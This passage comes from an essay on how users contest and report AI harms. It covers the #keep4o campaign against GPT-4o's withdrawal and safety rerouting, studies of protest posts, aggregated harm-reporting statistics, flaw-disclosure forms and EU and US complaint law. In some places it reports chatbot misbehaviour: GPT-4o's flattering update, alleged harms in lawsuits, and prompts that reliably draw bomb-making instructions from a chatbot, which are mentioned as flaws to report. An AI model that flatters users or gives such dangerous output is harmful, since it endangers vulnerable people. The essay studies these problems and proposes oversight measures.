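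Developers also have a serious argument against explaining each decision in full. Identifying the sentence that triggered a block would help an honest biologist, but it would also show a weapons-maker what to disguise. People with harmful aims can open many accounts and test a filter repeatedly. Anthropic gave the risk of such probing as its reason for hiding the limit on AI development, in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). It said that a visible filter must be robust because users can probe it, which takes time to achieve, while a hidden filter can be narrower and produce fewer false positives. The company warned that users might see more false positives once it made the filter visible.

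This argument justifies keeping the exact rules and thresholds secret, but not hiding that a filter has intervened. Anthropic now tells Fable users when a fallback happens, and it gives software developers the general category of a refusal. An AI developer could also tell a banned user which policy she allegedly broke, let her explain herself, and have someone who didn't make the original decision review the case. If even that would reveal too much, an outside reviewer bound to secrecy could examine the evidence for her. Publishing the error rate from a random audit would help an attacker very little.

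## Public protest when a model is changed or withdrawn

Users can appeal a ban, but they usually have no formal way to object when a company withdraws a model from everyone. A thumbs-down only rates an answer from the replacement. Users who didn't want to lose GPT-4o therefore protested on social media. Their campaign, known by the hashtag #keep4o, got the model back within days in August 2025 but failed to prevent its withdrawal in February 2026.

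### Removed on Thursday, promised back on Friday

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and began removing eight older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o, until then the default. It wanted to replace a confusing menu of models with a router, software that picks a model for each request. Willison (2025) pointed out in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that there was no notice period. As soon as GPT-5 reached a customer's account, the older models disappeared and old conversations reopened in GPT-5.

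Some users had lost a way of working, and others felt they had lost a confidant, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. One customer quoted in Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Brings Back Legacy ChatGPT 4o Model in Response to Outcry* (2025) had used GPT-4o for creative ideas, o3 for logic, o3-Pro for research and GPT-4.5 for writing. Many people also resented GPT-5's model router because they couldn't control which model answered them, Goldman (2025) reported in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*.

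On Friday, Altman announced on Reddit that GPT-4o would return for ChatGPT Plus subscribers, and that OpenAI would "watch usage to determine how long to support it". By the following Tuesday, all paying users had it back, and Altman had promised "plenty of notice" before any future withdrawal. He said the sudden removal was a mistake because people had depended on the old models in their work. Free users did not get GPT-4o back.

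### A different model in the middle of a conversation

The next dispute was about a safety measure. On 2 September 2025, OpenAI said in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those where its system detected signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, "regardless of which model a person first selected". Reasoning models spend longer working through a problem before they answer, and OpenAI's tests had found that they followed its safety guidelines more consistently.

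Later that month, users noticed that some replies in their GPT-4o conversations came from a different model. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that OpenAI was testing the new routing (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The switch applied to one message at a time, and ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked. Suppose a man who has been talking to GPT-4o about his late wife writes that he can't face the weekend. If the next reply comes in a different voice, he has to ask to find out why.

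On 3 October, OpenAI began sending these messages to an updated GPT-5 Instant instead, according to its *Model Release Notes*. The company said this model now handled distress as well as the slower reasoning model did. Users got their replies sooner, but OpenAI still overrode their choice of model.

The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) alleges that the router reacted to personal language of any kind, not only to distress. It also cites a survey of 604 people that members of the movement helped run. Among respondents who used GPT-4o as an accessibility aid, 79% said the routing made it harder or impossible to use, and many said they avoided the chatbot during a crisis so that it wouldn't intervene. A survey that campaigners helped run can't show how common these problems were among all users. But if people hide their distress to keep the model they prefer, the safety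 measure will miss some of those who need it most. OpenAI could test this by checking whether users mention distress less often after being rerouted.

### The final withdrawal

During a livestream in late October, questions about GPT-4o outnumbered all others. Altman said that some users loved the model but that it had harmed others. He promised to keep it available to paying adults for the time being. This account comes from To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report.

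On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. More than 20,000 people signed petitions against the decision. Campaigners demanded the model's return, an apology and the release of its weights (the numbers that would let other people run it). They also threatened to cancel their subscriptions en masse. OpenAI withdrew the model on schedule.

The 15 days' notice was far shorter than the several months Platformer had recommended after the first protest. Businesses and universities had longer, and could use GPT-4o in their own customised chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. The campaigners said that software developers, who reach OpenAI's models through a separate service called the API, had about 80 days' notice before they lost the latest version. An older version stayed available through the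 API, and Fortune (2026) reported that some users were trying to rebuild their companions with it.

### What the protesters wrote

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag #Keep4o from 6 to 14 August 2025. Two researchers read and labelled every post. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o, 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks, and 6% did both. One user wrote of a companion called Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui". A creative professional called the loss "a huge blow to business". The posts came from only 381 accounts, about four posts each, so the percentages can't be taken as the views of GPT-4o's users in general.

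Lai then tested whether losing a choice had turned private grievances into a demand for rights. She used lists of words and phrases to find posts that mentioned a loss of choice and posts that claimed rights, such as consent or a say in decisions. Of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 27.7% also claimed rights, compared with 14.9% of the others. There was no clear link between mentioning a loss of choice and expressing grief or betrayal. Among posts with the strongest language, such as "forced" or "imposed", 51.6% claimed rights, but this was a small sample (16 of 31 posts).

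Lai treats these results as associations. The two measures are also close in meaning, since someone who complains that OpenAI forced a model on her will naturally ask for a choice. The campaigners overstate the study when they say in their press release that Lai proved the uprising was "mathematically predictable".

Lai's reading of the posts explains well why so few people talked about moving to a rival. Users who believed their companion existed only in GPT-4o couldn't keep it by switching, so they protested instead.

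*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) followed the campaign for longer, covering 61,846 original posts in 38 languages by 6,270 accounts from August 2025 to March 2026. GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model in dispute, sorted the posts into categories Wu had defined. Of the 57,419 posts with a clear enough meaning, 15% were mainly about OpenAI's response and whether users could trust it, 15% were about experiences with GPT-4o, and 2% were about alternatives. About 40% gave a reason for keeping the model or opposing changes to it, and 48% made a specific demand. A post could count under more than one heading.

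| Reason | Share of posts with a reason | Demand | Share of posts with a demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust and an ongoing relationship | 37% | Explain decisions and take responsibility for them | 46% |
| Style and quality of replies | 31% | Restore or keep GPT-4o | 42% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% | Stop rerouting and other changes to its behaviour | 21% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28% | Give users more control over models | 20% |
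| Wider social or ethical value | 25% | Stop stigmatising users | 13% |
| Personal support and shared history | 11% | Make transitions fairer | 12% |

Only 1% of the posts that made a demand asked for compensation or another specific remedy. Demands for the model itself were slightly less common than demands for accountability, many of which OpenAI could have met without keeping GPT-4o.

The order of these demands is tentative, because Wu has so far checked only how reliably the posts were sorted by reason, not by demand, using 200 posts. One human researcher and a majority of five AI models agreed moderately well on the six main reasons, with scores from 0.52 to 0.80 on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The average account posted about ten times, so a few very active people could have shaped the results. Users who welcomed the change, or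 never noticed it, had little reason to use the hashtag.

### One user in a thousand

OpenAI (2026) justified withdrawing GPT-4o partly by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Campaigners objected that this percentage includes free users, who couldn't choose it. The objection is fair. If one user in 20 paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of paying users. Even paying users had to select GPT-4o from a submenu for each new chat.

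By either measure, the model's remaining users were a small minority. But ChatGPT has so many users that 0.1% of them could be hundreds of thousands of people, far more than the number who posted. The percentage also doesn't measure how much each person stood to lose, just as a count of raters' picks didn't measure how much the Pell Grant mattered to poorer students.

When OpenAI announced GPT-4o's withdrawal, it cited low use and better replacements and didn't mention safety. But To Vima reported that OpenAI officials said in internal meetings that they were scrapping the model partly because they found its potential for harm difficult to contain. If so, the campaigners were responding to only some of the company's reasons. If OpenAI had published its evidence of harm, the campaigners could have disputed it or proposed conditions for keeping the model.

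Some of that evidence was already public. By February 2026, a California judge had decided to consolidate 13 lawsuits against OpenAI over ChatGPT users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide, suffered mental breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed someone else. The suits' claims are allegations, and some suits may not concern GPT-4o. The Human Line Project, a support group for victims, said most of the 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions it had compiled involved GPT-4o. However, GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default for 451 days, so it would appear in many such cases even if it were no more dangerous than other models.

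On the other side, Brandon Estrella, a 42-year-old marketer, said that GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt. Both kinds of account deserve serious attention, but neither can show whether the model prevented more harm than it caused.

### Whether later models had become less empathetic

Many protesters said newer models were cold. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested this with 14 scripted conversations about subjects such as grief, panic attacks and loneliness. They ran each conversation five times on each of three models, which produced 2,100 replies. An automated grader scored each reply from 1 to 10.

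| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were small enough to be due to chance. The newer models were better at recognising a crisis but more willing to give advice that should come from a professional. The result that most concerned the researchers came from a conversation with a 17-year-old who had a history of self-harm. GPT-4o's average score for recognising the crisis fell to 3.6 in the second and third replies, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8.

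These results are a reason to doubt that GPT-4o was the safer companion, but they don't show that the protesters imagined the change. GPT-5-mini wasn't the main replacement for GPT-4o for paying users. The researchers accessed all three models through the API and told them to be warm, which could have hidden a difference in how they usually respond. The grader belongs to the first author's company, and no human clinicians checked its scores. A user who missed GPT-4o's humour, or the way it talked about her novel, could be right that the model had changed, even if both models deserved the same empathy score.

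Keeman and Keeman suggest that people remembered GPT-4o's best moments because its replies varied more. Their experiment didn't test memory, and o4-mini didn't gain a similar following even though its empathy scores varied more than GPT-4o's.

### When a safety measure upsets the people it should protect

A woman whose conversation was helping her through her grief will probably object if rerouting interrupts it, and so will a man whose conversation was feeding his delusion. If both kinds of user are equally likely to complain, the company cannot tell from the number of complaints which kind of interruption is more common.

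Some people think attachment makes the testimony even weaker. John Gruber, writing on Daring Fireball, accepted the complaint about lost workflows but said that people who considered GPT-4o a partner or soulmate "need help". According to To Vima, OpenAI had trained updates to the model on millions of choices that users made between answers. A model trained this way will have loyal defenders whether or not it is good for them. The Star describes research by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which the heaviest users of ChatGPT had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't show that ChatGPT caused the problems, since people who are already unhappy may use it more.

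Some of the testimony may not be in the users' own words. *Bluesky Thread* (Kellogg, 2025) reproduces a post by an OpenAI employee known as roon, who had received many pleas to restore GPT-4o that were "clearly written by 4o". A person still chose to send each message, and someone who relies on the model for writing would naturally use it for this too. OpenAI could reasonably count such a message as a request, but should be careful about treating its arguments as the sender's own.

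Others argue that dismissing attached users ignores a real loss. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a study in which users of Replika, a companion app, expected to mourn their AI companion more than any other technology they were asked about. Only a pet ranked higher. The paper also reports that, after an unwelcome change to Replika or ChatGPT, signs of poor mental health were more common in posts by users who felt attached to their chatbot. Attachment is therefore a reason to withdraw a model more carefully, but it has little bearing on complaints from people who had simply built their work around GPT-4o.

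Campaigners also had reason to complain of contempt. In November 2025, roon wrote of GPT-4o, "I hope it dies soon", in a post that Wu quotes. People who expect ridicule are less likely to describe their experience honestly, so the company loses information it can't get from usage figures.

Both views are partly right, because the protesters were making different claims. A user can reliably report that a reply upset her, that she lost a routine that got her through the evening, or that the new model did not retain her characters' names. She is much less able to judge whether GPT-4o was making her more isolated, or whether it would have detected that she was suicidal. The clinicians who compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o for OpenAI provide better evidence on that question, and they found fewer undesired answers from GPT-5.

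A developer could take the objections seriously without giving users a veto over safety. It could ask people who complain about rerouting for permission to show the exchange to an independent clinician. It could also introduce such a measure for randomly chosen users first, then ask them and the others a few weeks later how they were sleeping, working and getting on with friends. If the rerouted users were doing better, the measure would be worth keeping even if they were angrier. If they were doing worse, or had stopped talking about their distress, the protesters would have been right that the measure harmed users, not only that users disliked it.

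### Why the first protest succeeded

The evidence that protest brought GPT-4o back in August 2025 is strong. OpenAI had given no sign that it planned to restore the model, changed its mind in a day, and said it did so after feedback from some of its paying users. *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that Altman conceded the company had handled the launch badly.

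The second protest failed even though posting reached its highest level around the final withdrawal, according to Wu's data. OpenAI's position had changed since August, when it took eight models from everyone at once and gave programmers and researchers reason to complain alongside people who missed a companion. By February, most users had moved to newer models, and this time OpenAI had given notice. It had also weakened the case for keeping the old model by releasing GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which it said it had made warmer and easier to customise in response to the first protest.

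The risks of keeping GPT-4o were also clearer. The plaintiffs' lawyers say their lawsuits pushed OpenAI to act, and the reported internal discussions suggest that safety played a part. But low use, better replacements and legal pressure were all reasons to withdraw the model, so outsiders can't tell which was decisive.

In August, the protesters won more time with GPT-4o but no say in when it would end. Those terms also helped OpenAI later. Altman had promised to watch usage, but hadn't said how low it would have to fall before the company withdrew the model, or which users would be counted. He had promised plenty of notice without giving a number of days.

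OpenAI has since given longer notice for some models. In May 2026, it announced that it would remove GPT-4.5 from ChatGPT after 30 days and o3 after 90. The campaign may have influenced these periods, but OpenAI gave no reason for them in its release notes.

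## Reporting harms and pooling the reports

People whom a chatbot harms one at a time can't find one another as easily as GPT-4o's defenders, who all lost the same thing at once and could gather around a hashtag. The woman whose chatbot approved ibuprofen for her father can't tell whether the mistake was a rare one or has affected thousands of others, and neither can the developer if hers is the only report. A system with hundreds of millions of users will sometimes give terrible advice, and some people who report harm will be wrong about its cause. But if 40 people report the same pair of drugs in a month when other pairs get two or three reports each, chance is unlikely to explain it.

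### From single reports to a pattern

Aggregated individual reporting means collecting individual reports about one system and analysing them together. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) set out what this requires in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*. An administrator first chooses the system to evaluate. That choice determines the affected population, whose members may report their own experiences. For a chatbot, the population could include users' relatives, which would let the father on warfarin send a report. The administrator analyses the reports as they arrive and acts when they show certain patterns.

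Their model is the US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which two federal health agencies run. Patients may report problems that follow a vaccination, while manufacturers and health professionals must report some of them. Each report names the vaccine, the symptom and some details about the patient. A single report can't establish that the vaccine caused the symptom, so officials look for symptoms that follow a particular vaccine unusually often, then investigate those.

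The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint to the bank concerned, which has to respond. That helps the individual customer, much as an account appeal helps a banned user. But Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that came from analysing the complaints together, even though academic researchers have found worrying trends in the same data.

The administrator can be the developer, a business customer or an outside body. The hospital example below comes from a real study, and the other two are hypothetical.

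| Administrator | System | What people report | Pattern that would trigger action | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | ChatGPT | Conversations and comments | A new version flatters users dangerously | Restore the earlier version |
| Business customer | A hospital's AI note-taker | Clinicians' comments and corrections | Repeated errors with medicines taken on a schedule | Tell the maker and warn clinicians |
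| Outside body | A bank's loan algorithm | Applicants' details and claims of discrimination | Creditworthy Black applicants are refused more often | Gather evidence for a lawsuit |

A developer that collects reports of harm knows when it changed the model and can repair it directly, but it can also ignore the findings or keep them secret. An outside body can go to the press or to court, but it sees little beyond the reports and may run out of money. In 2021, the Mozilla Foundation published a study in which volunteers used a browser extension to report YouTube videos they regretted watching. YouTube's recommendations accounted for a disproportionate share of those videos, and people who didn't speak English fared worst. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm. FairFare, which pools ride-hailing drivers' pay data, had a clearer effect, as its figures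 helped drivers organise and influenced legislation.

As of June 2026, Dai and colleagues knew of no aggregated reporting system in mainstream use for AI. Developers look for patterns in other ways. Anthropic's Clio, for instance, groups Claude conversations by subject. It might reveal that many people ask about painkillers, but not whether the father in the ibuprofen conversation bled, because that conversation ended before anyone could know.

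### Finding a group with too many reports

Some faults hurt one group much more than others, and the administrator may not know in advance which group to watch. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, a paper with the same lead author, developed a statistical test for this. It compares a group's share of the reports, μ, with its share of everyone who used the system, μ⁰. The administrator picks a factor β, and the test looks for evidence that

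μ > β × μ⁰

Suppose people over 75 make up 10% of a chatbot's users. With β = 2, the test looks for evidence that they send more than 20% of the reports.

An administrator who checks after every new report will eventually see a coincidence that looks like a pattern. One version of the test deals with this by treating evidence as winnings from a bet. An imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets that the next report will come from someone over 75, at odds that would be fair if this group sent exactly 20% of reports. Each report multiplies the gambler's money by

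1 + λ × (x − β × μ⁰)

Here x is 1 if the report comes from the group and 0 if it doesn't, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the bet. With λ at 0.5, a report from someone over 75 multiplies the money by 1.4, and any other report multiplies it by 0.9. If the group sends 20% or less of the reports, the gambler can't expect to gain, and the chance of ever reaching $100 is at most 1 in 100 however long the betting goes on, so the administrator can check as often as she likes.

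When the test monitors several groups, each has its own gambler. The test flags a group once its gambler's money reaches the number of groups divided by the false-alarm risk the administrator will accept. With 29 groups and a 10% risk, that is $290. If people over 75 actually sent 40% of reports, their gambler would typically reach $290 after about 80 reports. The real test adjusts the size of the bet as reports come in.

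Dai and colleagues tried the test on VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. Doctors had noticed individual cases in early 2021, but only later studies confirmed that young men were most at risk. The researchers ran the test on the reports in their original order, with 29 groups defined by age and sex. With β = 2, the betting version flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. With β = 3, it flagged the men after 80 reports and the boys after 302.

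These numbers are very small, but the researchers already knew the answer and tested only for myocarditis. A real administrator would have to watch many symptoms or wait for doctors to suggest one. Watching 100 symptoms instead of one would less than double the number of reports needed. The gambler in the example would need $29,000, which would take about 144 reports instead of 80.

A chatbot's administrator would also need someone to sort the reports into types before counting them, because people describe bad advice in their own words. The test also requires each group's share of all users. The researchers estimated this for vaccines from government figures, but for a chatbot, usually only the developer could estimate it.

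### Equal harm, unequal reporting

The test detects an excess of reports, which may not mean an excess of harm. If a chatbot harms 2% of its users in each of two groups, but harmed users in the smaller group are twice as likely to report it, that group will have twice the rate of reports despite having the same rate of harm.

| | Smaller group | Larger group |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 10,000 | 90,000 |
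| Users harmed (2%) | 200 | 1,800 |
| Share of harmed users who report | 10% | 5% |
| Reports | 20 | 90 |
| Reports per 10,000 users | 20 | 10 |

Judging by the reports alone, the smaller group suffers twice as much harm, but its members may be more likely to report harm because they have more free time or belong to an organisation that told them about the form.

Dai and colleagues deal with this by making an assumption about how much reporting can vary. They divide the number of reports by the number of people actually harmed, both for the group and for the whole population. If the group's ratio is at most b times the population's, and the group's share of reports is at least β times its share of users, then

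relative risk ≥ β / b

where relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate. In their example, β is 1.75 and b is 1.25, so the group suffers harm at least 40% more often than average.

With enough reports, an administrator who used those numbers on the table above would wrongly conclude that the smaller group suffered at least 40% more harm than average, when its members suffered exactly the average amount. The test would flag the group because it makes up 10% of users but sends 18% of reports, about 1.82 times its share. But 10% of harmed people in the group report, compared with 5.5% of all harmed people, so b should be 1.82. The formula then gives 0.96, which is no evidence of extra harm.

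Uneven reporting can also hide a real problem. If the chatbot harmed 4% of the smaller group but only 2.5% of those people reported it, the group would again send 10 reports per 10,000 users, the same as the larger group, and the test would find nothing. People who are very ill, don't read the language of the form, or never learn that an AI was involved are especially likely to go uncounted.

An administrator can't estimate b from the reports alone, but could do so by asking a random sample of users whether the chatbot had harmed them and whether they had reported it. At a harm rate of 2%, a survey of 5,000 people would find only about 100 who had been harmed, so the survey would have to be large and would be expensive to repeat often.

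Some reports will also be mistaken or malicious. For the vaccine data, the researchers assumed that no group sent mistaken reports at more than twice the population's overall reporting rate, so they started with β = 2. That assumption may be too optimistic for a chatbot with organised fans and enemies. In their paper on aggregated reporting, Dai and colleagues mention review bombing, in which a crowd floods a site with hostile ratings. People who resent a model for replacing their favourite could similarly flood a reporting system with complaints about it.

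### Three years of posts about ChatGPT

People already describe their experiences with AI in public, without filling in a form. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026), Dai, Garcia and colleagues analysed 137,154 posts by 89,346 people on Reddit's main ChatGPT forum between December 2022 and November 2025. They used software to sort the posts into recurring topics and tracked each topic's share of posts over time.

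The share of posts about using ChatGPT for therapy or emotional support rose from 0.7% in January 2023 to 3.0% in November 2025. The share about attachment or companionship rose from 0.6% to a peak of 3.8% in April 2025. Both began to climb steadily after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The two trends were largely separate, since only 364 posts concerned both subjects.

To find out how early someone could have noticed the growth in therapy posts, the researchers built a monitor that processed the posts in date order and learned a new set of topics whenever the old set described new posts badly. It raised an alert about the growth on 29 October 2024, about six months before OpenAI rolled back its flattering GPT-4o update.

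Hindsight probably helped, because the researchers chose by hand which topics to test, knowing which ones had turned out to matter. Posts thanking ChatGPT would have set off an alert at about the same time, and few people would have taken that alert as a warning. The result also depended on how well the software recognised the topic. The monitor never raised an alert about therapy when it used the topics it had learned by March 2023.

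The posts can't show how many ChatGPT users relied on it emotionally. Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, white and educated, and people tend to post about what seems new or upsetting. A habit can therefore spread while posts about it become rarer, as seems to have happened with using ChatGPT for programming. The posts also can't prove that GPT-4o caused the rise, because OpenAI introduced a memory feature and a new voice mode within a few months of releasing it. And the posts don't measure harm, since many people wrote that ChatGPT had helped them through a bad time.

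Usage figures, however, don't show how much a use matters to people, and a use that accounts for few messages can matter a great deal to those who send them. OpenAI's researchers reported in September 2025 that only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages concerned companionship or social and emotional issues. Yet in the week after GPT-5's release, at least 406 of the 1,332 posts complaining about the new model or the loss of the old one, about 30%, involved emotional use.

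OpenAI might not have learned much from an alert in October 2024. Its safety document for GPT-4o had discussed emotional reliance that August, and Altman later said the company had been tracking such use for about a year before GPT-5's release. Outsiders had more to gain, since they had only scattered anecdotes. With a trend and dates to cite, a journalist or regulator could have asked OpenAI what its own data showed.

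### Incident databases and flaw reports

Unlike VAERS, the best-known collections of AI harms mostly record news events, such as the New Orleans police using facial recognition software that the city had banned. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from the public, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that gathers news stories about AI from around the world. These databases cover every kind of AI system, so they are useful for learning what can go wrong, but the number of entries is a poor measure of how often any one system fails. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that documented incidents are increasing, which could reflect more harm, more use of AI or more attention from journalists.

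Flaw disclosure comes from computer security, where a researcher who finds a weakness tells the maker so they can fix it. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, define a flaw broadly, as conditions or behaviour that allow a system to violate a stated or implied policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects. A flaw needn't have hurt anyone yet. One good report can be enough when staff can reproduce the flaw, for example by entering a prompt that reliably makes a chatbot explain how to build a bomb. They can't confirm a claim of loan discrimination from a single report, because one refused loan looks the same whether or not the algorithm is biased.

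Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting flaws or incidents, run by developers, security agencies and independent groups. Many AI researchers they spoke to didn't know the systems existed. The forms had between 7 and 53 questions. To identify the AI system involved, most asked only for the model's name, although developers also need to know the version and whether the person used it through a website, an app or another company's product. Only 3 of the 12 allowed anonymous reports. The researchers found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the same flaw probably affects them all, so a person who wants to alert every affected developer has to fill out several forms.

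Their remedy is a single form, FLARE-AI, with six required questions and up to about 30 in all. It can send the same report to many developers, agencies and databases. They designed it after consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but haven't yet tested whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs. FLARE-AI doesn't store reports centrally, which protects the people who send them but means someone else would have to notice that 40 reports described the same pair of drugs. Dai and colleagues briefly suggest combining the two approaches in their own proposal, and they recommend reusing much of the reporting procedure that Longpre and others published in 2025.

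Reporting can carry legal risks. Someone who deliberately tests a chatbot for dangerous behaviour may break its terms of service, and the developer could ban or sue her. Safe harbour, meaning legal protection for people who test in good faith, is essential according to Longpre and colleagues. This protection has to come from developers or the law, not from a better reporting form. The risk is greatest with sexual images of children, because possessing the evidence can itself be a crime. FLARE-AI asks about such images at the start and directs people to the appropriate authorities instead of accepting the report. A patient who comes across bad medical advice faces much less legal risk, but she may not want a company to know about her illness.

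### Complaints to regulators

Article 85 of the European Union's AI Act provides a way to complain that doesn't depend on the developer. Anyone with grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act may complain to the responsible authority. The authority must take complaints into account in its supervision, according to the text reproduced in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, but the article doesn't require it to rule on each one.

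The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces parts of the EU AI Act, had published three complaint routes by August 2026. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* describes who can use them.

| Route | Who can use it | What it covers | Anonymous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints tool | Any person or organisation | AI systems whose maker also built the underlying model, and AI in very large online platforms and search engines | No |
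| Downstream channel | Businesses that build on another company's model | The model provider's legal duties | No |
| Whistleblower tool | People with a professional connection to a provider | Harmful practices and other violations | Yes |

An ordinary user can complain to the AI Office about ChatGPT because OpenAI makes both the product and the model. If she got wrong advice about ibuprofen from a pharmacy chain's app that ran on another company's model, she would normally complain to a national authority. Either way, she has to allege a breach of the Act, and the wrong advice may not be one.

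Companies have separate duties to report. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) lists serious-incident reports among the obligations of model providers. These reports go to the authorities, and the Act doesn't require companies to publish them. A business customer could complain through the downstream channel if a provider failed to report an incident, but a member of the public couldn't use the general tool, because it excludes breaches of model providers' obligations. Article 73 also requires incident reports on high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, but PPC Land notes that the EU has postponed its deadlines for high-risk systems to 2027.

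California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days. The office must also let the public report such incidents and, from 2027, produce an anonymised summary each year. But the law defines these incidents narrowly. They include catastrophic harm and a loss of control over a model that injures someone, but not bad advice given to one patient. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report safety incidents to the state.

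These laws mostly help regulators look for breaches or disasters. Dai's test needs many reports of ordinary harms, along with figures on how many people used the system. None of the three laws requires a developer to collect both and publish the results.

### What developers share

Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) examined how much 13 organisations publish about the effects of their models. The nonprofit's researchers reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports. The 13 include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, according to Smith (2026), in *Report on foundation model impacts released*.

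The leading organisations had made moderate progress since 2025 in reporting incidents and policy violations, and the rest had made limited progress. Both groups had made moderate progress in sharing user feedback. These ratings measure change, so an organisation with a moderate rating could still publish very little. According to the review, the public has more information than ever about how people use AI, but doesn't know how common harms or serious incidents are. Providers do report sexual images of children that users upload or generate. They put more effort into collecting feedback on security risks than on broader safety concerns.

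Companies share some information privately. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and other members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, have agreed to exchange information about threats, vulnerabilities and new capabilities. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes the agreement as limited to national security and public safety, including weapons and advanced cyberattacks. It probably would not cover repeated bad answers about blood thinners, for example.

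Independent researchers fill part of the gap. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) found that they study bias and harmful content more broadly and rigorously than developers do. But only developers can give authoritative information on some subjects, such as where training data came from, and interviews suggested that developers often neglect these disclosures unless a regulator requires them or disclosure helps sell the product. Outsiders also can't see how many people ask a chatbot about drug combinations. A developer could publish that number every month beside the number of harm reports on the subject, without revealing anyone's conversation.

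### Who counts as the public

Every pool of reports leaves some people out. *Who is the public?* (Dai, 2026) compares several ways of deciding whom to listen to. Dai wrote it after running a workshop at the University of California, Berkeley.

One method is to study users' posts or conversations. This shows what people do with a chatbot in real life, but researchers can seldom tell from a conversation why someone asked or what happened afterwards. Dai also calls users "a very particular choice" of public. In a poll presented at the workshop, for example, AI experts and users of Claude were generally positive about AI, while a representative sample of Americans was generally negative.

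Another way to gather reports is to recruit people for studies and polls. Researchers can ask about motives and outcomes, and include people who never use AI. But academic studies typically pay at most $10 an hour, which is below the minimum wage in 30 US states. Workshop participants weren't sure how this affects who takes part. Dai considers polls good enough for a rough sense of the public mood. National polls have found new data centres about as unpopular as nuclear or coal plants, or more so. People in San Francisco's AI industry tended to dismiss the opposition as misinformation.

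A third possibility is to let anyone submit a report. Like public posts, these reports can reveal problems that no researcher thought to ask about. An administrator could also ask what happened after the conversation and accept reports from people who never used the chatbot, such as the father on warfarin. But reporting would again be unequal, because people choose whether to report. The administrator could combine the methods, using open reports to discover problems and a random survey to estimate how common they are. She would still have to decide whose problems belong in the system. A family worried about noise from the data centre next door has a complaint about AI, but couldn't enter it on a form for identifying which chatbot answer caused the harm.

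## Taking part in decisions about what is built

People can report a harm only after someone has built the system that caused it. Participatory design brings them in earlier, while they can still change what a system is for or argue that nobody should build it.

*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) traces participatory design to Scandinavia in the 1960s, where it gave workers a part in planning their jobs and workplaces. Researchers later used it for office software, health care and robots. Its roots in labour organising gave it the political aim of sharing control of a technology between its designers and the people who will live with it. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) describes workshops where participants and designers meet on neutral ground to tell stories about the work, act out situations and build rough prototypes together.

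In an opinion survey, the designer decides what people are asked. A pharmacy chain planning a chatbot for questions about medicines might ask customers which of four answers about ibuprofen they prefer. In a workshop, a man who takes warfarin, his daughter and a pharmacist could act out an evening when his knee hurts. The father might point out that the person typing often isn't the patient, and the pharmacist that most such questions come after closing time. They might end up asking for a night telephone line instead of a chatbot, an option the survey did not include. Delgado and colleagues cite critics who call it "pseudo-participation" when people only choose between options that someone else wrote.

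Designers who leave people out may also waste their own work. In Boston, developers and policymakers designed software to set school start times in a way that would reduce racial disparities. According to Lee and colleagues, the designers overlooked other values and constraints that mattered to the community. People objected, and the software was never used.

### Models that vote for people

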